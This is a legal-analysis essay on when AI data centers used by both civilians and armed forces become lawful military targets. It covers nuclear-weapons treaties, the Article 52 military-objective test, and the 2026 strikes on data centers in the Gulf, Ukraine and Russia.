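American military instructions from the late 1990s required legal advisers to review all operational plans, including preplanned targets, for compliance with domestic and international law. Strategic Command's lawyers stressed that the instructions made no exception for nuclear weapons.

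The command tested this in a 1997 nuclear exercise called Global Guardian. Charles Dunlap, then its chief lawyer, described the results in an article that Hayes includes among the papers. Military lawyers and paralegals served on the command's battle staffs around the clock and joined the team that planned new strikes. By then 96% of the command's personnel had received training in the law of armed conflict.

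The timing of the review would matter for an AI campus. Lawyers who approve a target in peacetime rely on what intelligence analysts know then. But State B's armed forces could end their contract, or move their work to another site, without changing anything that a satellite can see. A two-year-old approval would therefore be weak evidence that the campus was still a military objective on the day of the strike. And if State A added the campus to its plans during a crisis, its lawyers might have only hours to review it.

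Service members also have a duty to refuse some orders. A 2018 briefing by Strategic Command's lawyers told staff to refuse clearly illegal orders, but to presume that other orders are lawful unless they know of specific facts that show otherwise. Subordinates do not ordinarily have to second-guess a superior's judgment on proportionality. The 1995 memorandum cited the Nuremberg trials and the case of William Calley, the American officer convicted of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, to show that obedience does not excuse killing people who are plainly civilians.

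An order to destroy a city to terrorize its inhabitants would be clearly illegal. Whether a strike on State B's campus was illegal would seldom be as clear to the people carrying it out. They would hear that it was a military computing site, and might hear nothing about the hospitals that depend on it or the town 3 km away. A missile crew may not even know what its missile is aimed at. The duty to refuse is thus a weak safeguard in this case, and most of the responsibility falls on those who choose the target. The 1995 memorandum made a similar point about Strategic Command, which writes the nuclear options that a president chooses from and so cannot use the president's order as an excuse if one of those options is illegal.

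The same lawyers argued that legality strengthens deterrence because crews are more likely to carry out orders they believe are lawful, and an adversary who knows this has more reason to be afraid. The 1995 memorandum warned that orders to deliberately target noncombatants would probably lead to refusals on grounds of conscience.

### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

Since 1996, most of the world's countries have tried to create the general ban that the Court could not find. On July 7, 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The Japanese disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki gives this total in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026). The Netherlands voted against the treaty and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states took no part in the negotiations. The treaty entered into force on January 22, 2021.

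Under Article 1 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer or receive nuclear weapons, or to use or threaten to use them. Parties also may not assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, seek or receive such help, or allow anyone to station nuclear weapons on their territory. Because these prohibitions apply "under any circumstances," a party cannot plead self-defense to justify violating them.

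The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to a UN report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they became a majority of the world's countries on September 26, 2025, when Kyrgyzstan signed and Ghana ratified, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed or ratified it, and neither has any country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of these "umbrella states", 29 of them in Europe.

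The parties held their first review conference in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called on all other states to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The declaration and decisions did not change the obligations of states outside the treaty.

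### Has the treaty changed customary law?

*Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, published by NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says that international law now prohibits nuclear weapons, along with chemical and biological weapons. This is correct for states that have joined the treaty. A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, so the claim would be correct for them only if the ban had also become customary law.

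Supporters of that view can point to changes since 1996, when the Court described a "nascent" *opinio juris* against nuclear weapons, held back by many states' continued reliance on deterrence. Since then, a majority of states have signed or ratified a treaty that calls the weapons unacceptable in any circumstances, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts the share of all states that support it at 71%. The period without nuclear use in war has grown from about 50 years to 81. Treaties have helped create custom before, and custom does not require unanimity.

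The stronger argument is that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has not created a customary ban. In its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, the International Court of Justice said that a treaty rule can become custom if practice is extensive and includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Nuclear-armed states are an obvious example, though supporters of a ban answer that fallout and famine would specially affect everyone else. Nuclear-armed states are modernizing their arsenals, and their allies are taking on larger nuclear roles. In October 2018, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly declared that they did not accept any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law. Under a widely accepted doctrine, a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming is not bound by it. So even if a customary ban emerged,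 it would probably not bind the governments most able to launch a nuclear strike on a data center.

According to NTI, opponents also argue that the ban treaty is divisive and could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. These objections concern whether the ban is wise and have no bearing on whether it is customary international law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has its own problems, as its latest review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement.

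The treaty may have more influence by shaping how courts interpret existing rules. Its preamble states that any use of nuclear weapons would be contrary to the law of armed conflict, which already binds State A. If most states interpret the rules on distinction and proportionality this way, a future court might give their view some weight, but it would also have to consider the opposing view of the nuclear-armed states. For now, it is safest to judge State A's strike by the targeting rules that all sides accept.

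### Allies that help with a strike

The TPNW could still affect a nuclear strike on the campus if State A needed help. Suppose State C, an ally of A, is a party to the treaty. The treaty would bar C from lending A an airfield for the attack, refueling its bombers or supplying the location of the campus's cooling plant to help plan it, because all of these would be assistance. Even if B's army was using the campus to attack C, C could ask A only for a conventional strike, because asking for a nuclear one would be encouraging a prohibited act.

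Several parties to the treaty have military ties with nuclear powers. New Zealand shares intelligence with the United States and the United Kingdom, the Philippines has a defense treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan belongs to a military alliance led by Russia. The treaty does not prohibit alliances or joint operations as such. General cooperation that later proves useful for a nuclear strike is harder to judge. If New Zealand had routinely shared reports on foreign data centers, and an ally later used one of those reports to choose a nuclear target, New Zealand would probably not have broken the treaty. It almost certainly would have if it had kept supplying reports after learning of the plan.

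Overflight raises a similar problem. Strategic Command's 2005 guide explains that ballistic missiles travel through space and need no country's permission, while a bomber or cruise missile that crosses a country without consent violates its sovereignty. A TPNW party that consented to overflight for a nuclear attack would be assisting the attack. In 1995, long before the treaty existed, the command's lawyers warned that countries that regard nuclear weapons as unlawful might refuse to cooperate in a nuclear operation even while supporting a conventional one.

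State C could not avoid this by quickly withdrawing from the treaty, because withdrawal takes effect only after 12 months. If C is a party to an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

The TPNW constrains allies less if they have not joined it, but other law still limits the help they can give with a strike. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an illegal act is itself responsible if the act would also have been illegal for the helper. If A's strike violated the customary rules on targeting, an ally that knew this and supplied the coordinates would also be responsible, whether or not it had signed the TPNW.

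### Nuclear-free zones and promises to non-nuclear states

A data center's location may protect it more than the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) does. States have created nuclear-weapon-free zones by treaty in five populated regions: Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Each treaty has a protocol for the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A power that ratifies the protocol promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members.

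The promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons is broadest in Latin America, where all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have ratified the protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. US Strategic Command's 2005 guide for its lawyers states that US law therefore prohibits using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. The promise covers the members' territory regardless of the type of target, so an AI campus in Brazil or Mexico would be protected even if an army rented part of it.

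Coverage is uneven elsewhere. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have ratified the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. The United States had signed all three but ratified none as of 2025, and the 2005 guide treats protocols the United States has only signed as politically rather than legally binding. None of these five states had joined the Southeast Asian protocol by mid-2025, although China had said it was willing to. Malaysia, which has one of the world's fastest-growing clusters of data centers, therefore lacked that protocol's protection. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have made no promises under any of these protocols.

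The promises also have exceptions. When they ratified the Latin American protocol, the United Kingdom and the United States said that they might reconsider if a member committed aggression with the support of a nuclear power. France preserved its full right of self-defense, and the Soviet Union reserved a right to review its obligations in similar cases. The International Court of Justice noted that the members of the zone had not objected to any of these statements. The 2005 guide goes further and reserves "all options" against a state that attacks the United States with weapons of mass destruction, even if that state is inside a zone.

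Countries outside the zones must rely on general promises, known as negative security assurances. In April 1995 each of the five powers declared that it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All except China made an exception for any such state that carried out or sustained an attack on them, their forces or their allies "in association or alliance" with a nuclear-weapon state. Since 2010 the United States has worded its promise differently, limiting it to non-nuclear states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations. In 2018 it also reserved the right to adjust the promise as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack developed, a category that could include AI-driven cyberattacks.

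The legal force of these assurances is disputed. Dunlap sets out the American view that they are policy, and acknowledges that some commentators disagree. The 2005 guide notes a controversy over whether the United States may change its assurance while the non-nuclear states remain bound by the treaty they joined or extended because of it. Those states have a respectable argument that the assurances are binding. In 1974 the Court held that France was legally bound by its public statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests, because it had intended to be bound. But the wording of the 1995 declarations, and the five governments' later statements about them, make that intention harder to prove here.

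The nuclear powers' promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them do not protect data centers in the United States or China, where much of the world's AI computing is. They matter for host countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and belongs to no nuclear-free zone. Suppose American forces used servers at the Stargate campus there to direct an attack on Russia. Russia could argue that the Emirates had helped to sustain the attack in association with a nuclear power, and so had lost the protection of Russia's 1995 assurance. The Emirates could reply that leasing land to a cloud company is not sustaining an attack, especially if the government did not know how the servers were being used. The declarations do not define "sustained." If Russia were right, its promise would not apply, but the customary rules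 on targeting would still bind it.

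## When is a shared civilian and military data center a lawful target?

Even if State A has a right to use force and no treaty bars it from using a nuclear weapon, it may attack the AI campus only if the campus is a military objective. A shared data center can qualify even when nearly all of its customers are civilians. But State A must show that the particular buildings it targets qualify, based on the facts at the time of the attack, and knowing that State B's armed forces rent computing there is not enough.

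### The definition

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian and not a lawful target.

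Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, wrote *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* for Just Security after Ukrainian drones struck two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries in July 2026. He stresses that the amount of civilian use does not affect whether an object is a military objective. A power plant that supplies a military command post is a military objective even if civilians consume almost all of its electricity. The definition does not depend on whether an object is "critical" or "essential", though these words are common in public debate about such targets. So the hospitals that depend on State B's campus do not make it a civilian object, but State A must still consider them when it weighs civilian harm.

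### How a data center contributes to military action

Of the four criteria in the definition, nature and location rarely apply to commercial data centers. Nature covers inherently military things such as warplanes, which are targets even when parked. Some lawyers have also put oil installations and major transport routes in this category. Schmitt disagrees, because status by nature is permanent, whereas a civilian building that an army uses becomes civilian again once that use ends and nobody has good reason to expect it to resume. Location covers places such as a bridge on a supply route. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, think location would seldom matter unless the data center stood somewhere that already had military significance, such as a base.

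The other two criteria are use, meaning what an object does now, and purpose, meaning its intended future use. According to Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes, a data center clearly contributes to military action if it processes military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or powers military AI, but not if it only stores personnel files on civilian officials, such as park rangers for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

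The threshold for a military contribution is fairly low. Under the US Defense Department's manual, the contribution need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, requires a proximate link to the fighting. Much of what an army does in the cloud, including logistics, would probably count under both standards. Medical work is an exception because the law gives military medical services special protection. If State B's army kept only its soldiers' medical records on the campus, that use would not give State A a reason to attack. Training an AI model is a harder case because the model may not do any military work until long afterwards.

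In the United States' view, military objectives also include objects that help sustain the enemy's war effort economically, such as oil exported to pay for its army. On that view, State A might bomb the campus because State B's AI industry was paying for the war. Schmitt reports that most states and commentators reject this interpretation. They have good reason to, because nearly every productive business in a country at war pays taxes and would therefore become a target.

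### Contracts and future use

According to Just Security's analysis, a data center can be a lawful target only if it is in military service or certain to enter it, whether or not its owner has a contract with an army. A cloud company may own dozens of data centers, and the contract may not specify which of them will do the work. If a contract were enough, the Pentagon's main cloud contract would make a target of every data center that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle own.

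Alcala and Nasu give contracts more weight, arguing that ownership of the equipment, or a contract for its military use, can be enough to show how an adversary intends to use it, even if no military work has started. This conflicts less with the other view than it seems to, because contracts vary. If an air force has reserved a particular hall from next month, a commander can reasonably conclude that the hall will do military work. A general agreement to buy computing as needed does not support that conclusion about any hall. Schmitt's test is whether the evidence would convince a reasonable commander that the enemy will use the object for military purposes. Worst-case assumptions and the mere possibility of converting the object do not meet that standard.

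Alcala and Nasu are more permissive. They suggest that privately owned servers with exceptional processing power could qualify because an army might use them, for example to simulate a battle in real time. Their example is El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that supports the American nuclear stockpile. But El Capitan already serves a weapons program, so we can infer little from it about a commercial machine that no army has ever used. Any large AI data center could run military software, and if that were sufficient, all of them would be targets from the first day of a war. Alcala and Nasu do not want that result and warn against presuming that data centers are targetable, but Schmitt's demand for evidence of actual intentions is a more reliable way to avoid it.

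Davit Khachatryan makes a similar distinction in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026). A warehouse is in military use if supplies bound for the armed forces are passing through it, but not merely because it stocks electronics that any customer can order and a soldier might someday buy. By much the same reasoning, a server that anyone can rent is not in military use until an army rents it.

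### What counts as a definite military advantage

The second half of the definition requires that the attacker gain a definite military advantage. The American manual describes a definite advantage as concrete and perceptible, rather than hypothetical or speculative. According to Schmitt, economic damage, lower morale and general pressure on the enemy to give up do not count as military advantages. But an arbitration commission that heard claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia described "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" as an evident military advantage. Schmitt objects that this reading removes the word "military" from the rule.

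The requirement of a definite military advantage makes it harder for a government to justify destroying a data center to halt a rival's AI project. State A may fear that State B will come to dominate the world economy, or that B's AI will eventually make B's army unbeatable. Preventing economic dominance is not a military advantage, and the advantage of preventing a future unbeatable army may be too speculative to be definite. But the definition of a military objective does not depend on the attacker's motive. If B's army also uses the data center to select artillery targets, destroying it offers a definite military advantage even if A's leaders care mainly about the AI race.

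If an army stores the same files at several sites, destroying one site still brings a definite but small advantage, according to Just Security's analysis. Alcala and Nasu think it may not bring the required advantage at all. This disagreement matters more for storage than for computing, because files are much easier to duplicate than a gigawatt of working chips. But State B might still keep its army's programs running by moving them to other data centers and evicting the civilian customers there. The strike would then deprive the hospitals of computing while leaving the army with nearly as much as before.

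### When the attacker is unsure

Article 52 also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally used by civilians is not making an effective contribution to military action. The American manual rejected such a presumption until its 2023 revision, which directs commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

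Attackers are seldom completely certain about a target, and the law does not require them to be. According to Just Security's analysis, the tolerable amount of doubt depends on the value of the attack, its chances of success, how uncertain the attacker is and how much a mistake would harm civilians. That last factor should weigh heavily against State A, because conventional missiles fired at the wrong data center might kill its night shift, while a nuclear warhead could also kill people in the town. Under this reasoning, a government would need to be close to certain before launching a nuclear strike.

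It is hard to be certain what a data center is used for, because the halls look the same from outside whatever the computers are doing, and operators hide what they host. To find out, State A might have to intercept communications, recruit someone inside the company or break into its network. If none of that worked, the presumption would still protect the campus. B has its own duty to take feasible steps to protect civilians from attack, which can include keeping military work away from civilian systems. But A still has to know what it is attacking if B neglects that duty, even though this may seem to reward B for secrecy.

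### The company, the building and the server

An attacker has to decide which "object" it is assessing, and a whole industry or network is too large. Under Schmitt's rule, a finding about one bridge does not settle the status of the next, and Khachatryan applies the same rule to companies. By late August 2026, Ukraine had struck more than 20 Wildberries warehouses in a campaign that President Volodymyr Zelensky called "long-range sanctions". Khachatryan objects that sanctions apply to companies, whereas the definition of a military objective applies to objects. An attacker can sometimes assess the parts of an air defense network together because they share a military function, but the warehouses share only an owner.

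Cloud data centers have more in common than that, since one software system may manage dozens of them. But the same reasoning suggests that shared software alone does not make them all lawful targets. State A would have to show that a given data center was doing military work, or was going to, before adding it to its target list.

Each structure on a site has its own legal status. Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot where the army uses only some of the tanks. Those tanks are military objectives, and the others remain civilian. The status of a single building with both military and civilian uses is more controversial. The majority view is that military use of any part makes the whole building a military objective. Schmitt belongs to a minority who think the rest of the building stays civilian if an attacker can identify and precisely strike only the part in military use.

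Alcala and Nasu would evaluate each part of a data center separately: the physical facility with its power and cooling, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. The buildings and cooling equipment usually have no military character of their own, so their status depends on what the computers do. This approach helps to identify which equipment contributes to military action, but it may not narrow the target much. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, points out that cloud companies often keep military and civilian data on the same machines, separated only by software. An attacker can then argue that the shared hardware contributes to military action. A provider could weaken that argument by giving the army its own building, or one of the self-contained data center modules that Amazon makes for the Defense Department.

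Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it is, a military AI model stored on the campus could be a military objective in its own right, and a hospital's records would be civilian objects. If it is not, only the machines and buildings can be classified as military or civilian. An explosion destroys the machines either way, so for State A the dispute mostly affects what counts as civilian harm.

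When a building qualifies as a military objective, the United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not count damage to its civilian parts in judging whether an attack is proportionate, at least if the attacker cannot hit the military part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that damage. Both sides agree that civilians inside the building keep their protection.

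### The argument over the "dual-use" label

Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (2025) that the everyday term "dual-use" has created a "porous category" of objects that are plainly vital to civilians yet open to attack, and has made people less reluctant to attack them. They accept that many objects with this label have long been lawful targets. Most histories of attacks on such objects begin with the American-led bombing of Iraq's bridges and electrical grid in 1991. Hathaway and colleagues add data on American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018, whose targets included water systems, medical facilities, schools and banks.

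In March 2017, the American-led coalition bombed a three-story building near Raqqa, Syria. The coalition described it as a headquarters and weapons store used only by the Islamic State, and said that no civilians had been harmed. Human Rights Watch found that the building was a former boarding school full of displaced families, and documented at least 40 civilian deaths. The coalition later admitted to 40 civilian deaths, and by then called the building a "militant multifunctional center".

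Hathaway and Revkin recommend that armed forces gather better information about such targets and that states clarify the law, including the rules on proportionality and on objects that sustain a war economically. Their co-author Khan, a journalist, took no part in the proposals. The opposing view is that the existing test is good enough if people apply it honestly. Schmitt's account supports this view, though he was not replying to Hathaway and colleagues. The label "dual-use" has no legal effect, so it does not by itself make a building a lawful target. The attacker must still prove that the building contributes effectively to military action and that attacking it would bring a definite military advantage, and must then take precautions and comply with the rule on proportionality.

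The Raqqa case gives some support to both positions. The coalition had the facts wrong, and on the facts it believed, it did not need a looser definition to justify the strike. Clearer treaty wording would not have corrected its mistake about who was sleeping in the building. But when the threshold for military contribution is low and the attacker keeps its evidence secret, a weak claim is easy to make and hard to disprove. This problem is worse for data centers, because investigators could interview survivors of the school strike, but it may be impossible to establish afterwards what a burned-out server was computing.

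### The attacks of 2026

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. UNIDIR dates the damage to a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, to the same day, but the drone may have landed nearby and may have had a different target. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes the strikes as apparently the first direct military attack on an American "hyperscaler", or giant cloud company.

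Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. That cannot justify the strikes, because an attacker must identify a site's role before striking it. Just Security's analysis found no public evidence that any army was using the sites. According to the analysis, an army using them was more likely to be running AI than storing data, since computing close to the fighting reduces delays. If no army was using the sites or almost certain to use them, Iran unlawfully attacked civilian objects.

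On March 11 a missile hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. Georgia Tech, citing *The Jerusalem Post*, reports that American or Israeli forces apparently fired it, and gives no official justification. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, cites reports that the two countries' forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. Bank Sepah has absorbed several banks that belonged to Iran's armed forces, but handling soldiers' money contributes much less directly to the fighting than handling military intelligence. A link to the Guard would be better evidence that a data center was a lawful target, depending on what its computers were doing.

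Iranian state media announced on March 31 that Iran would target a list of American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Georgia Tech also mentions a reported drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1 and an Iranian claim to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. Khachatryan's criticism of Ukraine's Wildberries campaign also applies to threats against named companies, because a company is not a military objective.

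Russia began a more sustained campaign in September. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) counts at least eight Ukrainian companies whose data centers Russian forces damaged or destroyed between September 23 and October 8. The campaign may have started earlier, since the Chinese article *俄军为何转向打击乌数据中心 战争目标清单再扩大* (2026), dated September 12, already asked why Russia had turned to such targets. Russia's Defense Ministry gave a military reason for most of the strikes whose details are public:

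- **September 25, Datagroup, Kyiv.** The ministry said the site processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026).
- **September 26, Cosmonova, Kyiv.** The data center had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels, as Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reported.
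- **September 27, Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Kyiv.** The ministry announced these strikes that day, saying the companies' sites provided high-speed internet to the armed forces. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) quotes its joke about a "digital detox" for Ukrainian soldiers.
- **September 29, Bi-mobile and Parkovyi, Kyiv.** Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026) names the two sites. The ministry said that one carried information that included military intelligence, and that the other supported state and commercial services, some of which the army needed, according to Sputnik's *俄国防部：俄军在基辅市击中两数据处理中心* (2026).
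- **September 30, De Novo, Kyiv.** The ministry called it a main point for exchanging internet traffic in the army's interest, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).

Using a data center for military communications or intelligence processing can make it a target, so most of these claims, if true, would satisfy the first half of the definition. The claim about "services the army needed" is much weaker, because an army also needs food, electricity and banking. The ministry's statements in these reports contain no evidence. The Datagroup and Cosmonova sites were inside office buildings, and on the majority view about whole structures, one room of military servers could turn an entire office block into a military objective. Datagroup said its services kept running from backup sites, so it is unclear whether Russia gained any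 definite advantage.

Ukraine responded in October by attacking Russian data centers. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) lists drone attacks on three data centers of the internet company Yandex, in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Ukrainian forces also hit a data center and AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in Balakovo on October 14, and a data center serving the social network VKontakte in St. Petersburg on October 18.

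The Sasovo data center occupies former premises of a machine-tool plant that supplies defense enterprises, and Meduza initially reported that it was unclear which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit. If the plant was the target, the damage to Yandex was incidental. But Zelensky soon described the strike as a response to Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centers, according to UNN's *Они били по нашим дата-центрам, мы ответили* (2026) and Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). ABC News reports no official Ukrainian reason for the attacks on Sberbank and VKontakte.

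Retaliation does not make a data center a military objective. Russia and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I, and Article 52 expressly prohibits reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine could still have had a lawful ground that it did not publish. The Sasovo site houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers, which train neural networks, and Russia's armed forces may have been using them, though Zelensky's explanation does not depend on whether they were.

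*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions that the Russian and Ukrainian attacks raise. *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Коледа, 2026), published by the pro-Russian outlet ANNA News, summarizes their view as being that Ukraine's strikes may be unlawful because Ukraine has not shown that the sites had a military use. This account needs some caution because its headline states as fact that Ukraine is breaking international law, and it leaves out their assessment of Russia's conduct, although their article covers both countries' justifications. The point it attributes to them is sound, and it applies equally to Russia, which has asserted a military use without proving one.

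### How much the attacks reveal about the law

The evidence so far suggests that the old test remains in force, although a year of attacks on data centers could in principle change customary law. Russia nearly always claimed that the data center was serving Ukraine's army, and Iranian television at least mentioned military and intelligence work. The International Court of Justice reasoned in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that a state tends to confirm a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule. None of these governments argued that data centers are lawful targets as a class, or that commercial AI is a military objective by nature.

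The number of strikes does not show that they were legal. States often break the law of armed conflict, and the attackers gave no known legal argument for the strikes on Bank Sepah, Sberbank and VKontakte that other states could accept or reject. No court has ruled on any of these strikes. Outsiders also have difficulty judging them because they seldom know what the attacker knew, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* warns about strikes on refineries. A government may have good intelligence for an attack that looks baseless but refuse to reveal it, or it may confidently defend an attack without any evidence.

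### Applying the test to the invented campus

Suppose State A and State B are at war, and B's army uses its 30% of the campus to find targets in satellite images. Any hall that runs this work contributes effectively to military action. Destroying it would slow B's targeting, which is a definite military advantage unless B can move the work elsewhere almost at once. The substation and cooling plant that keep the hall running would probably qualify as military objectives too, for the same reason that a power plant supplying a command post does.

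How much of the campus is a lawful target depends on how the operator assigns the work. If the army has one hall to itself, only that hall and the equipment supporting it are military objectives. The other halls remain civilian objects, and State A cannot make them targets by describing the whole campus as one objective. If the software sends military jobs to whichever machines are free, every hall does some military work. On the majority view, every hall is then a military objective, and State B would have enlarged the lawful target by mixing military and civilian work.

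On Schmitt's minority view, State A would have to consider whether it could identify and hit only the part in military use. It should not be able to avoid this requirement by choosing a nuclear warhead. If A has conventional missiles that can destroy one wing of a building, the fact that a nuclear warhead would destroy the whole building is a poor reason to treat the other wings as military.

The case for treating the campus as a lawful target is weaker if B's army has signed the contract but has not started work. The contract is better evidence than a general agreement with a cloud company, because it covers a share of this particular campus. But it does not show what the army plans to run, so State A would also need intelligence about the planned work. Targeting software would support the case, but medical records would not.

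If the two countries are at peace, the definition still applies to A's first strike but is harder for A to satisfy. There is no fighting for the campus to contribute to, so A would have to point to operations that B's forces are preparing. A would also have to show that the strike offered a definite advantage in a war that A was about to start.

In the last case, State B's army does not use the campus or plan to, and State A wants to destroy the campus only because the world's most capable AI model runs there. The campus is then a civilian object, and State A must not attack it with any weapon, even if it has good reason to fear the model.

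## Does training an AI model contribute to military action?

The armed forces cannot use a model until its training ends, and it may then run on computers somewhere else. The "use" and "purpose" tests are therefore harder to apply to training than to inference. Training a model for the armed forces probably contributes to military action, but a company's training run for its own customers does not, unless there is good evidence that the armed forces will use the resulting model.

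### Running AI for current operations

Inference for a war in progress is the easy case, since a data center used to pick targets for B's artillery is plainly in military use. Some data centers do little besides military work. The Intercept, an American news site, reports that Microsoft reserves two regions of its cloud for the Pentagon and hosts them in Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data center working solely or primarily for the military is a lawful target.

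### Training under a military contract

Suppose instead that B's air force has commissioned a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images, and the campus will spend two months training it. The nearest comparison is an arms factory, which can be a military objective even before its weapons are finished. *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, a Just Security critique of an opinion by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), says lawyers universally agree that a factory making weapons or military equipment can be a military objective if attacking it offers a definite military advantage.

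A weapons laboratory is an even closer comparison, because its work may take years to reach a battlefield. In *Legitimate Military Objectives*, the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein lists laboratories that develop new weapons among the objects that are military by nature, along with computer centers that help to run a war and privately owned arms factories.

A commercial data center training a model for an air force would not be military by nature, since hospitals could use the same machines afterward. But during the training it would be doing the work of a weapons laboratory, which is a current military use. Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a site could become a target if it was currently training a model that armed forces use in operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects.

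His example concerns a model that is already in military service. State A would have a weaker case if B's air force were still training a first version. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes cites a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which requires the contribution to military action to be "actual and discernible". Training a targeting system that the air force had ordered should meet that standard. Training an experimental model that the air force was funding but might never adopt would be more doubtful.

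### How certain a future use must be

If military work has not started, the attacker has to rely on the object's purpose. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration body, applied this test to the Hirgigo power station, near the Eritrean port of Massawa. According to the award, reproduced in the ICRC's *Eritrea’s Claims 1, 3, 5, 9–13, 14, 21, 25 & 26*, two Ethiopian jets bombed the station on May 28, 2000. Workers had finished building the station but were still testing it. Eritrea said that its forces had their own generators and that its Defense Ministry used no more than 4% of the non-military power supply.

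Ethiopia replied that a state at war should not have to wait for the enemy to switch a plant on before attacking it. A majority of the Commission agreed. It found that Massawa's port and naval base were military objectives, that the plant supplying them was old, and that Hirgigo was its intended replacement. Eritrea had also placed anti-aircraft guns nearby, which suggested that its army valued the station, though they did not make it a target. The ruling remains controversial. *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's Interpretation of the Rules* (Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa, 2025) disputes how the majority applied the definition of a military objective.

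The Hirgigo ruling helps State A because it implies that a nearly finished AI campus could be a target if B's army was going to move its work there. It also shows that a product's many civilian uses do not rule out a military purpose, since electricity is about as general-purpose as a product can be. But the majority could name the naval base that the station was going to supply, while a state that merely fears a rival's AI has no such specific military use to cite.

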